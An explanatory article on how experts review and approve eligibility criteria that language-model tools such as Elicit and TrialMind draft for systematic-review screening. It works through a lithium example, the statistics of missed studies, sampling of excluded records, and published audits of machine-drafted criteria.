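# Human review of machine-generated eligibility criteria before automated screening

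## How a research question becomes screening rules, and where an expert signs off

Eligibility criteria are the rules for which papers or patients to include in or exclude from a study. Researchers have traditionally written these rules themselves, but some research tools now use a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to draft them from a question in plain language. An expert then reads, edits and approves the draft, which is known as sign-off. The model applies the approved rules to every record in the collection, so sign-off is the last chance to correct a misunderstanding before it affects thousands of records.

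Most of these tools serve systematic reviews. A systematic review gathers all the studies that bear on a question, selects them by explicit criteria and combines their findings, so that doctors and regulators don't have to rely on a haphazard selection of papers. Elicit, a company that makes AI research software, describes reviews that start with up to 20,000 papers and end with 30 to 100. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, cite an analysis of 195 reviews that took an average of five experts and 67.3 weeks each.

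In medicine, reviewers usually break the question into four parts, known as PICO: the population (who the patients are), the intervention (what treatment they get), the comparison (what the treatment is compared with) and the outcome (what the study measures). Cochrane, an international organisation that produces health reviews and sets standards for them, requires authors to define their objectives in these terms first, because appropriate criteria depend on clear objectives. Turning PICO into rules still takes judgement. The outcome belongs in the question, but Cochrane warns that it should not always be a condition of entry, since a study may have measured an outcome without reporting it. A model that turned each part of PICO into a rule would exclude such studies.

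Selecting patients for a clinical trial from health records is similar to screening papers. Somebody has to compare the trial's eligibility criteria with each patient's record instead of an abstract, and a wrong rule can exclude a patient who should have been included. *Automated Eligibility Screening and its Evaluation* (Kusa, 2024) covers both problems, with one part on matching patients to trials and another on screening papers.

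### From the typed question to the screened record

The process starts when a researcher types a question. The model drafts criteria using only that question and any context the researcher adds. An expert signs off on the criteria before automated screening begins. The model then reads each record, usually a title and abstract at first, and judges it against every criterion. People may open individual decisions and overrule them, though not every team will do this for every record.

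When people screen by hand, the people who wrote the rules usually apply them. Cochrane's *Selecting studies* (2022), a set of training slides, tells authors to try the selection on a few papers first and to have two authors select independently, and notes that discussion may expose gaps in the criteria. Someone who knows what a rule was for therefore has many chances to notice that it is badly worded. Automated screening removes most of those chances, because the model applies its interpretation of the rule and continues to the next paper.

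### The sign-off screen in Elicit and TrialMind

Elicit has changed its interface since 2025. *Start a systematic review* describes the earlier version, which showed suggested criteria as columns in a table. If the collection held more than 100 papers, the tool applied the draft criteria to a random pilot set of 100. The user could refine a criterion, switch it off or add a new one as a question with the answers Yes, No or Maybe, and could click any cell to see the reasoning. A separate button then applied the criteria to all the papers. The user signed off on the criteria on the same screen used for pilot screening, which means applying the criteria to a small set and reading the results before the full run.

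In the instructions Elicit had online in early December 2026, the user enters a question of at most two or three sentences and can add definitions, PICO elements or ready-made criteria in a second box. Elicit generates screening criteria from both. The user edits, disables or adds criteria and clicks "Run screening", and the tool judges every gathered paper, up to 40,000 on the largest plan. The instructions still include a pilot subset, but only for data extraction, a later stage. Elicit's *Systematic Literature Reviews* promotes quick testing of different criteria before committing to one, but the team itself has to think of running a small collection first as a pilot.

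The logic that combines the criteria has changed too. At launch, Elicit sorted papers by how likely they were to meet all the criteria, so failing one could lower a paper's position without necessarily removing it. Elicit's *Introducing Strict Screening and 80-Paper Reports* (2025) then announced an option to mark a criterion as "strict", so that a clear failure removed the paper automatically while an unclear answer kept it in. Under the current rules, Elicit excludes a paper that fails any one criterion. The user can still overrule single decisions or move a slider afterwards to include more or fewer papers, but by default one bad rule now does more damage than it did in early 2025.

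Elicit also offers an API that lets other programs start reviews, and it provides a web link to each session for human oversight. The team decides whether an expert opens that link before screening runs.

TrialMind, the research system that Wang and colleagues built, takes a question in PICO form and generates a list of criteria, which users can check and edit. For each study, the model then scores every criterion as 1 for eligible, −1 for ineligible or 0 for uncertain. In the experiments, the system ranked studies by the sum of these scores. With five criteria, a study that meets four and fails one scores 4 − 1 = 3, which puts it below a study that meets all five and level with one that meets three and is uncertain on two. Elicit's current rule would exclude the study that fails one criterion. TrialMind's users can also choose another way to combine the scores, or block a criterion they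 distrust.

Both tools give an expert an editable list, but what happens next is much less clear. Wang and colleagues ran a user test in which two participants each picked the 10 most likely papers from sets of 100, some of which TrialMind had ranked beforehand. The test measured recall and time, but not whether anyone reading the draft criteria would catch a mistake in them.

### Checking the rules and checking the decisions

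An expert can check whether the criteria select what the researcher meant and whether the model applied them correctly to a given paper. The tools make the second check much easier than the first. Elicit backs every decision with a quote from the paper, which helps an expert spot a misapplied rule but may not reveal that the rule itself is wrong. If a rule mistakenly requires lithium alone, and the model excludes a study with a quote showing that patients also took carbamazepine, the quote supports the decision even though the researcher never meant to exclude such studies.

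A second reviewer won't necessarily catch a mistaken rule. In the dual review that Elicit offers to its largest customers, two people judge the papers independently after the criteria are set, and each sees the tool's recommendations but not the other person's choices. If both follow the same mistaken rule, they will agree with each other and with the tool, and the agreement statistics will be high. One of them might notice an odd exclusion and question the rule behind it, but only if they open a paper that reveals the problem.

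Two standard measures of screening performance are recall (or sensitivity), the share of relevant records that screening keeps, and specificity, the share of irrelevant records that it removes. Removing a relevant record is called a false exclusion, and it lowers recall. False exclusions are usually worse than keeping irrelevant records, because people look again at the records that screening keeps, but probably nobody reads the ones it removes.

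Whether a test uses human-written or machine-generated criteria affects what its recall measures. In *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* (2026), Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues from Pfizer and Elicit had the tool judge papers against each review's own eligibility criteria. The 96.9% recall they found on abstracts therefore applies to screening under rules that people had written. An earlier Elicit test started from research questions alone, so it also covered the drafting of criteria. In discussing the errors in that test, Elicit assumed that reviewers in practice "will likely carefully vet" the criteria before screening.

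The main reason to doubt that assumption is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. At sign-off, this bias may lead the expert to approve a rule that should not be there. The expert may also miss a criterion the machine left out, because nothing in a tidy list shows that one is missing.

### Five draft criteria for a question about lithium

One of the questions in that earlier Elicit test was "How effective is lithium in treating bipolar depression in adult patients?" It comes from a published review by Riedinger, van der Wee and colleagues (2023), *Lithium in bipolar depression*, which provides a human answer for comparison. Lithium is a long-established drug for bipolar disorder, in which periods of mania and depression alternate. The review accepted original articles in English that described lithium as a treatment for bipolar depression in adults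 and reported either the dose or the serum level (the concentration in the blood). It excluded case reports and ultimately included fifteen studies.

The five draft criteria below are an illustration, not the output of a tool, and they contain more mistakes than one would expect in a single real draft. A paper stays only if the answer to all five is "yes".

1. Did the study enrol adults with bipolar disorder?
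2. Did participants receive lithium alone, with no combination treatment?
3. Did the study compare lithium with placebo or another drug in a randomised trial?
4. Did participants reach a serum lithium level of at least 0.8 mmol/L?
5. Is the paper a case report?

The word "alone" in criterion 2 excludes combination treatment, a restriction the research question doesn't contain. Three of the 15 studies in the review gave lithium on top of carbamazepine, antidepressants or antipsychotics, so this one rule would reduce recall to 80% (12 of 15). The expert can see the word but may not object, because the restriction looks like good method and would be sensible in a different review.

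Criterion 4 has a wrong threshold that also looks plausible. Riedinger and colleagues mention guidelines that recommend a serum level of 0.8 to 1.2 mmol/L for bipolar depression, so an expert may well recognise the number and be reassured. But the review only required studies to report a dose or a level, whatever it was. Two of its three randomised trials had mean levels of 0.61 and 0.64 mmol/L. The first was the large double-blind, placebo-controlled trial that the review rates as its best evidence, and lithium did no better than placebo in it. Studies with higher levels had more favourable results, so this rule would exclude eligible papers and bias the remaining evidence toward lithium.

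Criterion 5 also has a negation error. The review was meant to exclude case reports, but the draft keeps only case reports, so taken literally it would remove all 15 studies. Anyone who remembers whether "Yes" means include or exclude can see the error on the page. It is probably the least dangerous mistake here, because a screening run that returned only case reports, or almost nothing with the other four rules in force, would alarm everybody. A reversed rule that affected only a few papers would be harder to notice.

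Criterion 3 puts two conditions in one rule. Six studies in the review alternated lithium with placebo in the same patients, and the review counts them as non-randomised. They meet the first condition but not the second, yet the model must return one answer. HSLS's *Planning Your Systematic Review to Reduce Screening Pain*, a guide from the University of Pittsburgh's health sciences library, recommends translating criteria into "simple, answerable questions". Splitting criterion 3 in two would at least show that requiring randomisation is a separate choice, and one that would exclude most of the studies, because only three of the 15 were randomised.

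A missing condition is harder to see. None of the five criteria requires that the patients were depressed when they took lithium, so studies of lithium for mania or relapse prevention would satisfy criterion 1. In the actual review, the reviewers screened 144 titles and abstracts and rejected 122 as out of scope, giving preventive treatment as the example. An expert can catch this kind of gap only by comparing the draft with a clear idea of what the review is for.

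Even the researchers' own written criteria may leave out a rule they applied. *Food for thought* (Riedinger, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reprints the review, includes the flowchart of how the team selected its studies. The team started with 1,169 records and removed 1,025 before title and abstract screening because they were not clinical trials. This was by far the largest cut in the review, but the stated inclusion criteria refer to "original articles" and don't include a restriction to clinical trials. A model working from the question could hardly have guessed this rule, and an expert comparing the model's draft with the published criteria would not have noticed that it was missing.

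The remaining kinds of misinterpretation can lead to the wrong selection of studies even when the criteria are worded well. In one kind, the model interprets a term too narrowly or too broadly. For example, criterion 1 specifies "adults with bipolar disorder", but in seven of the 15 studies only some of the depressed patients had bipolar depression (9 of 18 in one trial from 1975 and 6 of 22 in another from 1974). Riedinger and colleagues point out that psychiatry did not treat bipolar depression as a separate entity until 1980, so such mixed groups are to be expected in older studies. If the model requires all participants to have the disorder, it excludes nearly half the studies. If it accepts any study with some such patients, it keeps them. The expert can't tell from the criterion's wording which interpretation the model is using.

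A rule can also be too broad, and an expert can make it so while fixing another problem. Suppose the expert notices the restriction in criterion 2 and changes the rule to "Did participants receive lithium?" The new rule would also admit trials that test a second drug in patients already taking lithium. *Efficacy and safety of adjunctive therapy to lamotrigine, lithium, or valproate monotherapy* (Maruki, Utsumi and colleagues, 2022) reviews trials of this sort. Comparing an added drug with placebo in such patients won't show how well lithium works.

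The last kind is a rule that cannot be checked from an abstract. Elicit lists the difference between adults and adolescents among the criteria that may need the full paper, along with detailed descriptions of the treatment and specific outcome measures. That covers part of criterion 1, and the serum level in criterion 4 is likely to have the same problem. An expert who knows the older lithium papers may suspect this at sign-off, but the problem isn't visible in the wording of the rule. The effect on screening depends on how the tool handles missing information. TrialMind can record a 0, and the strict criteria that Elicit introduced in 2025 kept a paper when the answer was "Maybe". If the model answers "No" instead, the paper is excluded. Full-text screening in Elicit covers only papers that passed the abstract stage, so the tool never checks the text that would have settled the question.

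## What one wrong criterion costs, and which checks can find it

In the lithium example, a draft rule that demanded lithium alone would remove three of the review's 15 studies. Suppose a larger search on the same question returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are relevant, and 20 of those 100 tested lithium together with another drug. Automated screening will remove all 20 unless the expert deletes the word "alone" at sign-off. Assume that the model makes no other mistakes and that the expert has a 0.6 probability of catching this one.

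Each review loses either none or 20 studies, so its recall is either 100% or 80%, and the expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8 studies. A model that applies correct criteria but has an independent 8% chance of misjudging each relevant record also loses 8 studies on average. Its standard deviation is √(100 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 2.7, so most reviews lose between 5 and 11. Only about one review in 9,000 would lose 20 or more, compared with two in five when the risk is a wrong criterion. Average recall is 92% in both cases, so a test that reports only the average would give the same result for both.

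A more careful expert makes the loss less likely but not smaller. If the expert has a 0.9 probability of catching the error, the expected loss falls to 2 studies, but one review in ten still loses 20. We can't learn from this arithmetic how often experts actually catch a wrong rule.

The two kinds of error also remove different studies. Scattered mistakes remove a few studies of every type, which leaves less evidence but probably doesn't bias it much. The wrong rule removes every combination study, so a reader of the finished review might conclude that nobody had run any. However, one correction to the rule restores all 20. A check on the rules needs to find only one of them among the excluded records, provided that somebody asks why it is there, because the same rule excluded the other 19. Scattered mistakes have to be found one at a time.

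Losses at later screening steps add to those from a wrong criterion. Grossman and Cormack (2021) point out in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* that when filters are applied in sequence, overall recall is the product of their separate recalls. If the approved criteria cover only 80% of the relevant studies, a model that applies them with the 96.9% recall that Tang and colleagues measured keeps 0.80 × 0.969, or about 78%, of the relevant studies.

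### What human error rates leave out

People make many mistakes when they screen by hand, so a 20% loss may not sound unusual. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) analysed 25 reviews from one American centre, covering 329,332 logged decisions on abstracts and full texts. At the abstract stage, 10.76% of individual decisions disagreed with the final list of included studies. The rate ranged from 5.76% in haematology to 21.11% in primary care.

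The 10.76% figure counts both relevant studies that reviewers wrongly excluded and irrelevant ones they wrongly included, so it is not the share of relevant studies lost. Wrong inclusions were probably the majority of these errors. About 18% of records passed the abstract stage but only 5.5% ended up in a review, so roughly one record in eight passed and was rejected later. At least one reviewer had wrongly included each of those records.

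A mistaken criterion would hardly affect this human error rate, because a paper that both reviewers exclude never reaches the final list that served as the answer key. The study reports that it couldn't assess exclusions that both reviewers got wrong. The rate therefore mostly measures how unevenly people apply a rule, and comparing it with a model's error rate leaves out mistakes in the rule itself.

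Human mistakes aren't fully independent either. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites earlier work in which a person screening alone missed a median of 5% of the studies (range 0 to 58%). A review with few eligible studies can produce an extreme percentage by chance, but some of the worst cases may well come from a reviewer who misunderstood a criterion. The paper also cites two investigations of whether such losses matter. One found no change in the reviews' conclusions, and the other found substantial changes in three of six screenings.

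### A second reviewer who starts from the same draft

Having two people screen each abstract works well against scattered mistakes. *Single reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent relevant studies* (Gartlehner et al., 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 280 participants made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts. One reviewer missed 13.4% of the relevant studies and two reviewers missed 2.5%. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent and a paper stayed in whenever either reviewer included it, the pair would miss 0.134 × 0.134, or 1.8%, which is close to the observed 2.5%. But the participants worked from criteria fixed in advance, so the trial measured only whether they applied those criteria correctly.

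If two experts review the criteria at sign-off, each with a 0.6 probability of catching the word "alone", and they judge independently, the probability that both miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Adding the second expert would reduce the expected loss from 8 studies to 3.2.

But 0.6 may be an average over some errors that are easy to catch and others that are hard. Suppose that 60% of wrong rules are obvious to any competent expert and the other 40% look reasonable to everyone. Each expert still catches 60%, but the second catches nothing that the first missed, so the expected loss stays at 8. This can happen even if the two experts never talk to each other, as long as both start from the same plausible draft.

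Hospitals have used a similar safeguard for decades, in which a second nurse checks a drug before the first one gives it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) covers 5,140 doses observed at a children's hospital, 3,563 of which required a double-check. Only 36 of those (1.0%) got an independent check, while 92.5% got a "primed" one, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Required double-checking was not significantly associated with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), but the study included too few independent checks to show how well those work.

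The review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse check the dose against the original order before seeing the first nurse's verification. The equivalent at sign-off would be for a second expert to write down the essential criteria from the research question before opening the draft.

In an older experiment, having a partner made no significant difference to how often people followed an automated aid's wrong instructions. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, compared 48 students who monitored a simulated flight alone with 48 pairs who shared the job. The aid gave six wrong instructions that contradicted instruments the students knew to be accurate, and on average the students followed 3.25 of the six. The partner also had multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment tested a busy second person, which is perhaps realistic.

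Using another language model as the second reviewer has the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge applying the same scoring rules.

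In screening itself, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, measured agreement between models at 0.830, while the newer models' agreement with human decisions averaged only 0.365. Both scales have a maximum of 1, but they aren't directly comparable, and agreement is easy to reach when most records are obviously irrelevant. Still, two models agreeing on an exclusion is much less reassuring than two people reaching it separately.

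### Reading a sample of the excluded records

Someone could also look through what the criteria threw out. Suppose automated screening keeps 1,000 of the 10,000 records, including 80 relevant ones, and excludes 9,000, including the 20 combination studies. A random sample of 100 excluded records has about a 20% chance of containing at least one of the 20:

1 − (1 − 100/9,000)²⁰ ≈ 0.20

With a sample of 1,000 records, the chance rises to about 90%, and a team that wants 95% has to read about 1,250. Huotala and colleagues cite an average of 89 seconds per paper for human screening, so 1,000 records would take nearly 25 hours, a tenth of the reading the tool was meant to save.

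Lawyers call this check the elusion test. In large lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, often from a collection of millions, and uses search terms or software to discard most of it. Elusion is the share of the discarded documents that are relevant. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois considered such a test in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a dispute over drug prices. The two sides expected to agree on the search terms before anyone ran them, a kind of joint sign-off. The plaintiffs also wanted a random sample of the discarded documents afterwards, and the defendant objected to the cost. The court found the sample reasonable and proportionate because every search misses some relevant documents, and only checking the discarded ones could show how many.

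Low elusion is easy to mistake for high recall. In the lithium example, elusion is 20 out of 9,000, or 0.22%, while recall is 80%. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, warn against this confusion with a similar case. A sample of 1,500 discarded documents turns up 10 relevant ones, which puts elusion at 0.67%. The collection holds about 10,000 relevant documents in all, so the estimated recall is only 67%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 83%. (Several of these authors work for Relativity, which sells document review software, but the statistics are standard.)

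A sample with no relevant records doesn't rule out a serious loss of studies. Ahmadia and colleagues give the rule of three, which says that if a random sample of *n* records contains no relevant ones, one can be 95% confident that the true proportion is below about 3/*n*. If 300 sampled records contain none, elusion is probably under 1%. But 1% of 9,000 is 90 studies, more than the 80 that the review kept. Grossman and Cormack argue that samples of 385 or 2,400 documents, both common in legal practice, may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

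Repeating the test weakens it further. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes teams that draw a sample, continue the review if it contains a relevant document, and draw again until a sample contains none. This process tends to stop on a sample that missed the relevant documents by chance. Suppose the lithium team finds one combination study, puts it back by hand without correcting the rule, and takes a fresh sample of 1,000. Each sample has roughly a 10% chance of missing all the combination studies, so the chance that at least one of three samples misses them all is about 26%.

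Who reads the sample matters as much as its size. Grossman and Cormack compare assessors who know the earlier decisions to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend hiding the original decisions during a first pass, then revealing them and logging every change of mind. Hiding the decisions isn't enough to find a wrong criterion, because a reader who judges by the approved rules will exclude the combination study too. The sample tests the rules only if the reader judges the studies against the research question.

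### Testing the criteria on known relevant studies

A team can test the criteria on papers it already knows belong in the review, rather than search the excluded records for lost studies. If its ten known relevant studies are drawn at random from the 100, the chance that at least one is a combination study is about 90%. The team would have to read 1,000 excluded records for the same chance of finding a lost study, because only one in 450 of those records is a lost study, while the rule excludes one in five relevant studies.

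| Check | Chance of finding at least one of the 20 lost studies | Reading time at 89 seconds a record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random excluded records | 20% | 2.5 hours |
| 300 random excluded records | 49% | 7.4 hours |
| 1,000 random excluded records | 90% | 24.7 hours |
| 10 known relevant studies, drawn at random | 90% | None beyond what the team has already read |
| 10 known relevant studies, combination studies half as common | 65% | None beyond what the team has already read |
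| 10 known relevant studies, no combination studies | 0% | None beyond what the team has already read |

The last two rows are more realistic. Teams know some studies because they are famous, because earlier reviews cited them or because a colleague ran them. If the expert mostly remembers trials of lithium on its own, all ten may pass even though the criteria exclude every combination study. The same expert could also find the word "alone" natural at sign-off, so the test would be least likely to catch the error when the expert is most likely to miss it. A team that has already adjusted the criteria until its ten papers pass learns nothing new by testing on them again.

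Even with a proper random draw, passing the test is weaker evidence than it looks. Lewis and colleagues calculate that finding ten out of ten randomly chosen relevant documents shows only that recall is at least about 74%, at 95% confidence. A random draw also takes a lot of reading, because the team has to read random records to find relevant ones. If one record in 100 is relevant, finding ten means reading about 1,000.

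Dimm, in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, puts the usual requirement for estimating recall at about 400 documents divided by the share that are relevant. For the lithium search, that comes to 40,000 records, four times the whole collection. A team that only wants to expose a bad rule would probably do better to choose known studies for their variety rather than sample at random, and to include awkward ones, such as an old trial, a study of a mixed group of patients, or a study of an unusual drug combination. One combination study among the ten is enough to expose the rule, though the result can't be used to estimate overall recall.

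### Excluding records or ranking them

So far the model has excluded any record that fails one criterion, as Elicit now does. Under TrialMind's summed scores, a combination study that fails only the "alone" rule would stay in the ranking with a score of 3, and someone would read it only if the team went far enough down the list. The sum is the same whichever criterion fails, so a study of adolescents that meets the other four would also score 3, even though the adults-only rule is correct for this review.

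There is little direct evidence on how fixed yes-or-no rules and graded scores compare when a criterion is wrong. The closest is a pilot in *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (Mortezaagha and Rahgozar, 2025), which tested 16 papers, all relevant, against four criteria. Under fixed rules, between 44% and 81% of the papers met any given criterion, but only 2 met all four. Graded scores raised that to 8.

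Even in the graded system, each criterion on its own accepted at least 75% of the papers, but half the relevant papers were lost because they had to pass all four. The pilot is tiny, and because it contained no irrelevant papers, it can't show how much extra reading the graded approach would cause. It also didn't test ranking papers by their summed scores, since a paper still had to meet all four criteria to be included.

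Ranking can also make a wrong rule easier to find. Suppose the 1,000 records the strict rule keeps all score 5, and another 1,500, including the 20 combination studies, score 3 because they fail exactly one criterion. A team that stops after the first 1,000 loses the 20 studies under either method. If it also reads a random 150 of the 1,500, it has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one combination study, which is almost as good as reading 1,000 records from the whole excluded pile.

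A tool that excludes a study for failing any one criterion could offer the same shortcut if it kept the answer to each criterion. Huotala and colleagues found that working out the overall decision from separate answers made screening only slightly worse. The shortcut fails for a study that a second wrong criterion also rejects, such as a combination study with a serum level below 0.8 mmol/L. Such a study scores 1 and ranks lower, among records that the team has much less reason to open.

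## Audits of criteria drafted by language models

The lithium calculations assumed that the draft contained a wrong rule. Several groups have tried to find out how often that happens. They had a model draft criteria for a question that experts had already answered, then compared the draft, or the papers it selected, with the experts' version. Only Elicit traced lost papers to the criteria that excluded them.

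### Elicit's test on 58 published reviews

Elicit ran its audit in 2025, shortly after it launched its systematic review tool. Staff collected 58 published reviews on subjects including lithium, music therapy for offenders and advertising for study participants on social media. They entered only the main research question from each review. The tool drafted criteria from that question and applied them without an expert reviewing them first.

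To measure recall, Elicit needed papers that the tool should keep. A language model picked out studies that each review had included, and staff confirmed that these were in the review but didn't collect every included study. For papers that the tool should remove, Elicit entered the same 58 questions into Consensus, a search engine for academic papers, and used all the results except those that a language model rated too relevant.

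The tool kept 93.6% of the relevant papers and removed 62.8% of the irrelevant ones. In the search of 10,000 records with 100 relevant ones, that would leave about 3,700 irrelevant records for people to read. The tool might do better on a real search, because database searches return many papers that are obviously off topic and easy to remove, or worse, because they also return the near misses that Elicit took out of its test.

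The tool lost 6.4% of the relevant papers, and Elicit attributed half of these losses to "improperly generated screening criteria". Poorly drafted criteria therefore reduced recall by about 3.2 percentage points, as much as all other errors combined.

Elicit also estimated recall in real use at about 96.4%, assuming that reviewers would vet the criteria first. Removing exactly half of the 6.4-point loss would give 96.8%. The lower figure implies that bad criteria caused about 44% of the losses, which Elicit may have rounded up to "half". The difference is small and matters much less than the assumption about vetting.

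| Share of the papers lost to bad criteria that reviewers recover | Recall if bad criteria caused exactly half the losses | Recall if the maximum is Elicit's 96.4% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| Half | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| All | 96.8% | 96.4% |

Elicit's estimate, in the bottom row, holds only if reviewers find every bad criterion and fix it without introducing a new mistake. Nobody vetted the criteria in the test, so the result gives no reason to prefer the bottom row to the middle one. To reach an average recall of even 96%, reviewers would have to recover three quarters of the papers lost to bad criteria. An audit of this kind measures how many errors reach reviewers but not how many of them reviewers find.

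The rows give numbers of papers, and a reviewer who catches half of the bad criteria won't necessarily recover half of the lost papers. A reversed rule that removes nearly every study is easy to spot, so catching only the obvious errors might recover most of the lost papers. But the reviewer could recover less than half if the rules that remove the most papers look like sound methodology.

An average loss of 3.2 points could also come from large losses in a few reviews or smaller losses in many. Suppose all 58 reviews count equally and each has at most one bad criterion. If a bad criterion removes 20% of a review's relevant papers, as the word "alone" did in the lithium example, then about nine of the 58 reviews had one. If it removes half, about four did. Elicit didn't report how many drafts were faulty or how the losses were spread, so the share of drafts with a serious error could be anywhere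 from a few per cent to well above 16%.

It also did not report why so many irrelevant papers got through. A missing condition, like the one about depression in the lithium draft, would lower specificity without affecting recall. The tool kept 37.2% of irrelevant papers, and bad drafting may have caused some of these errors as well as half the false exclusions.

### Why Elicit's newer figures don't settle it

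Elicit's published figures have improved a great deal since then. In May 2026 Prasad, an Elicit employee, reported 97% for abstract screening in an evaluation using 994 Cochrane reviews. The study by Tang and colleagues, which Prasad co-authored, appears to describe the same test in more detail. The abstract stage covered 108 of the reviews, with 931 relevant and 5,162 irrelevant papers. The tool removed 92.5% of the irrelevant papers.

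People wrote the criteria in the newer test, so the rise in recall from 93.6% to 96.9% does not show that the tool now drafts better criteria. Elicit had earlier estimated that correct criteria would raise the 2025 tool's recall to about 96.4% with no improvement in the model. Specificity rose by nearly 30 points, probably in part because the models improved, although the two tests also used different papers.

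When Elicit announced the new version, it compared these results with those of pairs of human reviewers, who it said reach 98% sensitivity and 69% specificity on abstracts. It concluded that the tool "on its own" comes close to two people. That conclusion is fair when the tool applies criteria somebody else wrote, but only the older test measured how it performs when a customer types in a question and accepts the criteria it drafts.

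### Removing TrialMind's criteria one at a time

Wang and colleagues tested draft criteria by removing them. TrialMind drafted the criteria for published reviews of cancer treatments. The researchers gave it each review's title and the PICO elements from its abstract, which was more information than Elicit's tool had, so much of the interpretation was done before the model started.

For each review, TrialMind ranked 2,000 candidate papers by their summed scores. The researchers then dropped one criterion, ranked the papers again and compared how many of the studies included in the review appeared in the top 200. If that number rose, the criterion had made the ranking worse.

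Fourteen criteria did harm: one in hormone therapy, one in hyperthermia (treatment with heat), five in radiation and chemotherapy, and seven in immunotherapy. The most common result was no difference, and the remaining criteria helped. If each of the 100 reviews in the dataset had five criteria, 14 would be roughly 3% of the total.

A wrong criterion can easily pass this test. For example, 80 of the 100 relevant studies meet the rule requiring lithium alone and 20 don't, so the rule adds an average of 0.6 to a relevant study's score. If only 30% of the irrelevant papers meet it, because most of them are about other drugs, it takes an average of 0.4 off their scores. Removing the rule would then probably make the ranking worse, so it would pass the test even though it pushes every combination study down.

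Results of zero are hard to interpret too. Wang and colleagues suggest that many criteria overlap, so dropping one changes little. That is likely, but the top 200 is also a lenient cutoff when the average review has only about 22 studies to find. A bad criterion could move a study from 20th place to 190th without changing the result. If two criteria contain the same mistake, removing either one leaves the other in place, and both may look harmless. Removing criteria one at a time can't reveal one that the model left out.

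TrialMind's user test didn't involve editing criteria. Its two participants had 71.4% higher recall, in relative terms, and took 44.2% less time with ranked lists than with unranked ones. The recall gain is based on very little data, because recall improved in only two of the four reviews.

### Expert scores for criteria from three models

An expert can also grade the draft directly. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Large language models streamline automated systematic review*, asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Mixtral to draft criteria for a review their own group had published. The review compared adverse events in hip fracture surgery under general anaesthesia and under neuraxial anaesthesia, an injection near the spinal cord that numbs the lower body. The drafts received scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, integrity (roughly, completeness), relevance and consistency.

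The paper is inconsistent about who did the scoring. The abstract mentions three investigators, but the methods section describes one investigator from the earlier review who scored everything three times. Three scores from one person reflect only that person's judgment, with some noise. Either way, each average is based on three scores, so a one-point difference in a single score can produce a gap of 0.33 between two models.

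Claude 3 received an overall score of 4.33, Mixtral 4.25 and GPT-4 3.75. The paper reports that Claude 3 outperformed the others, but the P value for the comparison was 0.05, and the significance threshold was less than 0.05. Claude 3's accuracy score is 3.67 in the text and 4.67 in the table. Its overall score fits the table's figure better, although it doesn't match either figure exactly.

The drafts' omissions are more informative than their scores. Chen and Zhang found that the models understood the research question and produced satisfactory PICO elements, but didn't restrict the patients' age, specify the types of study or require at least one quantitative outcome. They warn that applying such criteria directly could create far too much work in later screening. Missing conditions like these would lower specificity in Elicit's test but wouldn't appear in its count of false exclusions.

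A draft can score around 4 out of 5 and still lack several of the rules that the reviewers used. The score can't be converted into the number of papers that a draft would wrongly exclude or keep, and Chen and Zhang didn't screen papers with the drafts to measure those errors. When they tested the same models on screening, they used the published criteria.

The study shows that an expert can find omissions in a draft under very favourable conditions. The scorer had inside knowledge of the review and could compare the draft with the review's actual criteria, but whoever signs off on a new draft has no such reference.

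### Audits from 2026

TrialMind and the anaesthesia study both used models from early 2024, and newer ones may well draft better criteria. The most direct recent test is in *MetaSyn*, where Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4, a much later OpenAI model. They ran two systems on 86 meta-analyses (reviews that combine the results of several studies statistically) from Nature Portfolio journals. They tested each system both with the published eligibility criteria and with criteria it had to write itself from the research question, the PICO elements and the search dates.

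The simpler system gave the model 200 papers in a single prompt and asked for a report listing the ones to include. The other, GPT-Researcher, is an agent that searches repeatedly before it writes. Precision in the table is the share of listed papers that were in the published review.

| System | Criteria | Agreement with published inclusion criteria | Agreement with published exclusion criteria | Recall | Precision |
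|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Published | 56.8% | 47.4% | 48.4% | 76.5% |
| Single prompt | Model's own | 52.6% | 47.3% | 47.4% | 78.5% |
| GPT-Researcher | Published | 61.1% | 57.7% | 30.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-Researcher | Model's own | 51.2% | 46.9% | 35.8% | 71.4% |

When the model wrote its own criteria, they looked less like the published ones, most clearly in GPT-Researcher. Yet recall hardly changed for the simple system and rose by 5.5 points for GPT-Researcher. These results could suggest that GPT-5.4 writes criteria as good as the experts'.

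The test can't support that, because both systems missed most of the relevant papers even with the published criteria. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues gave the simple system the published criteria and only papers that belonged in the review. It listed just 48.0% of them, although the prompt set no limit on the length of the list. A system that misses about half of the relevant papers with the right criteria is unlikely to show whether slightly different criteria would worsen the screening. Huotala and colleagues also found that the wording of criteria alone didn't explain poor screening.

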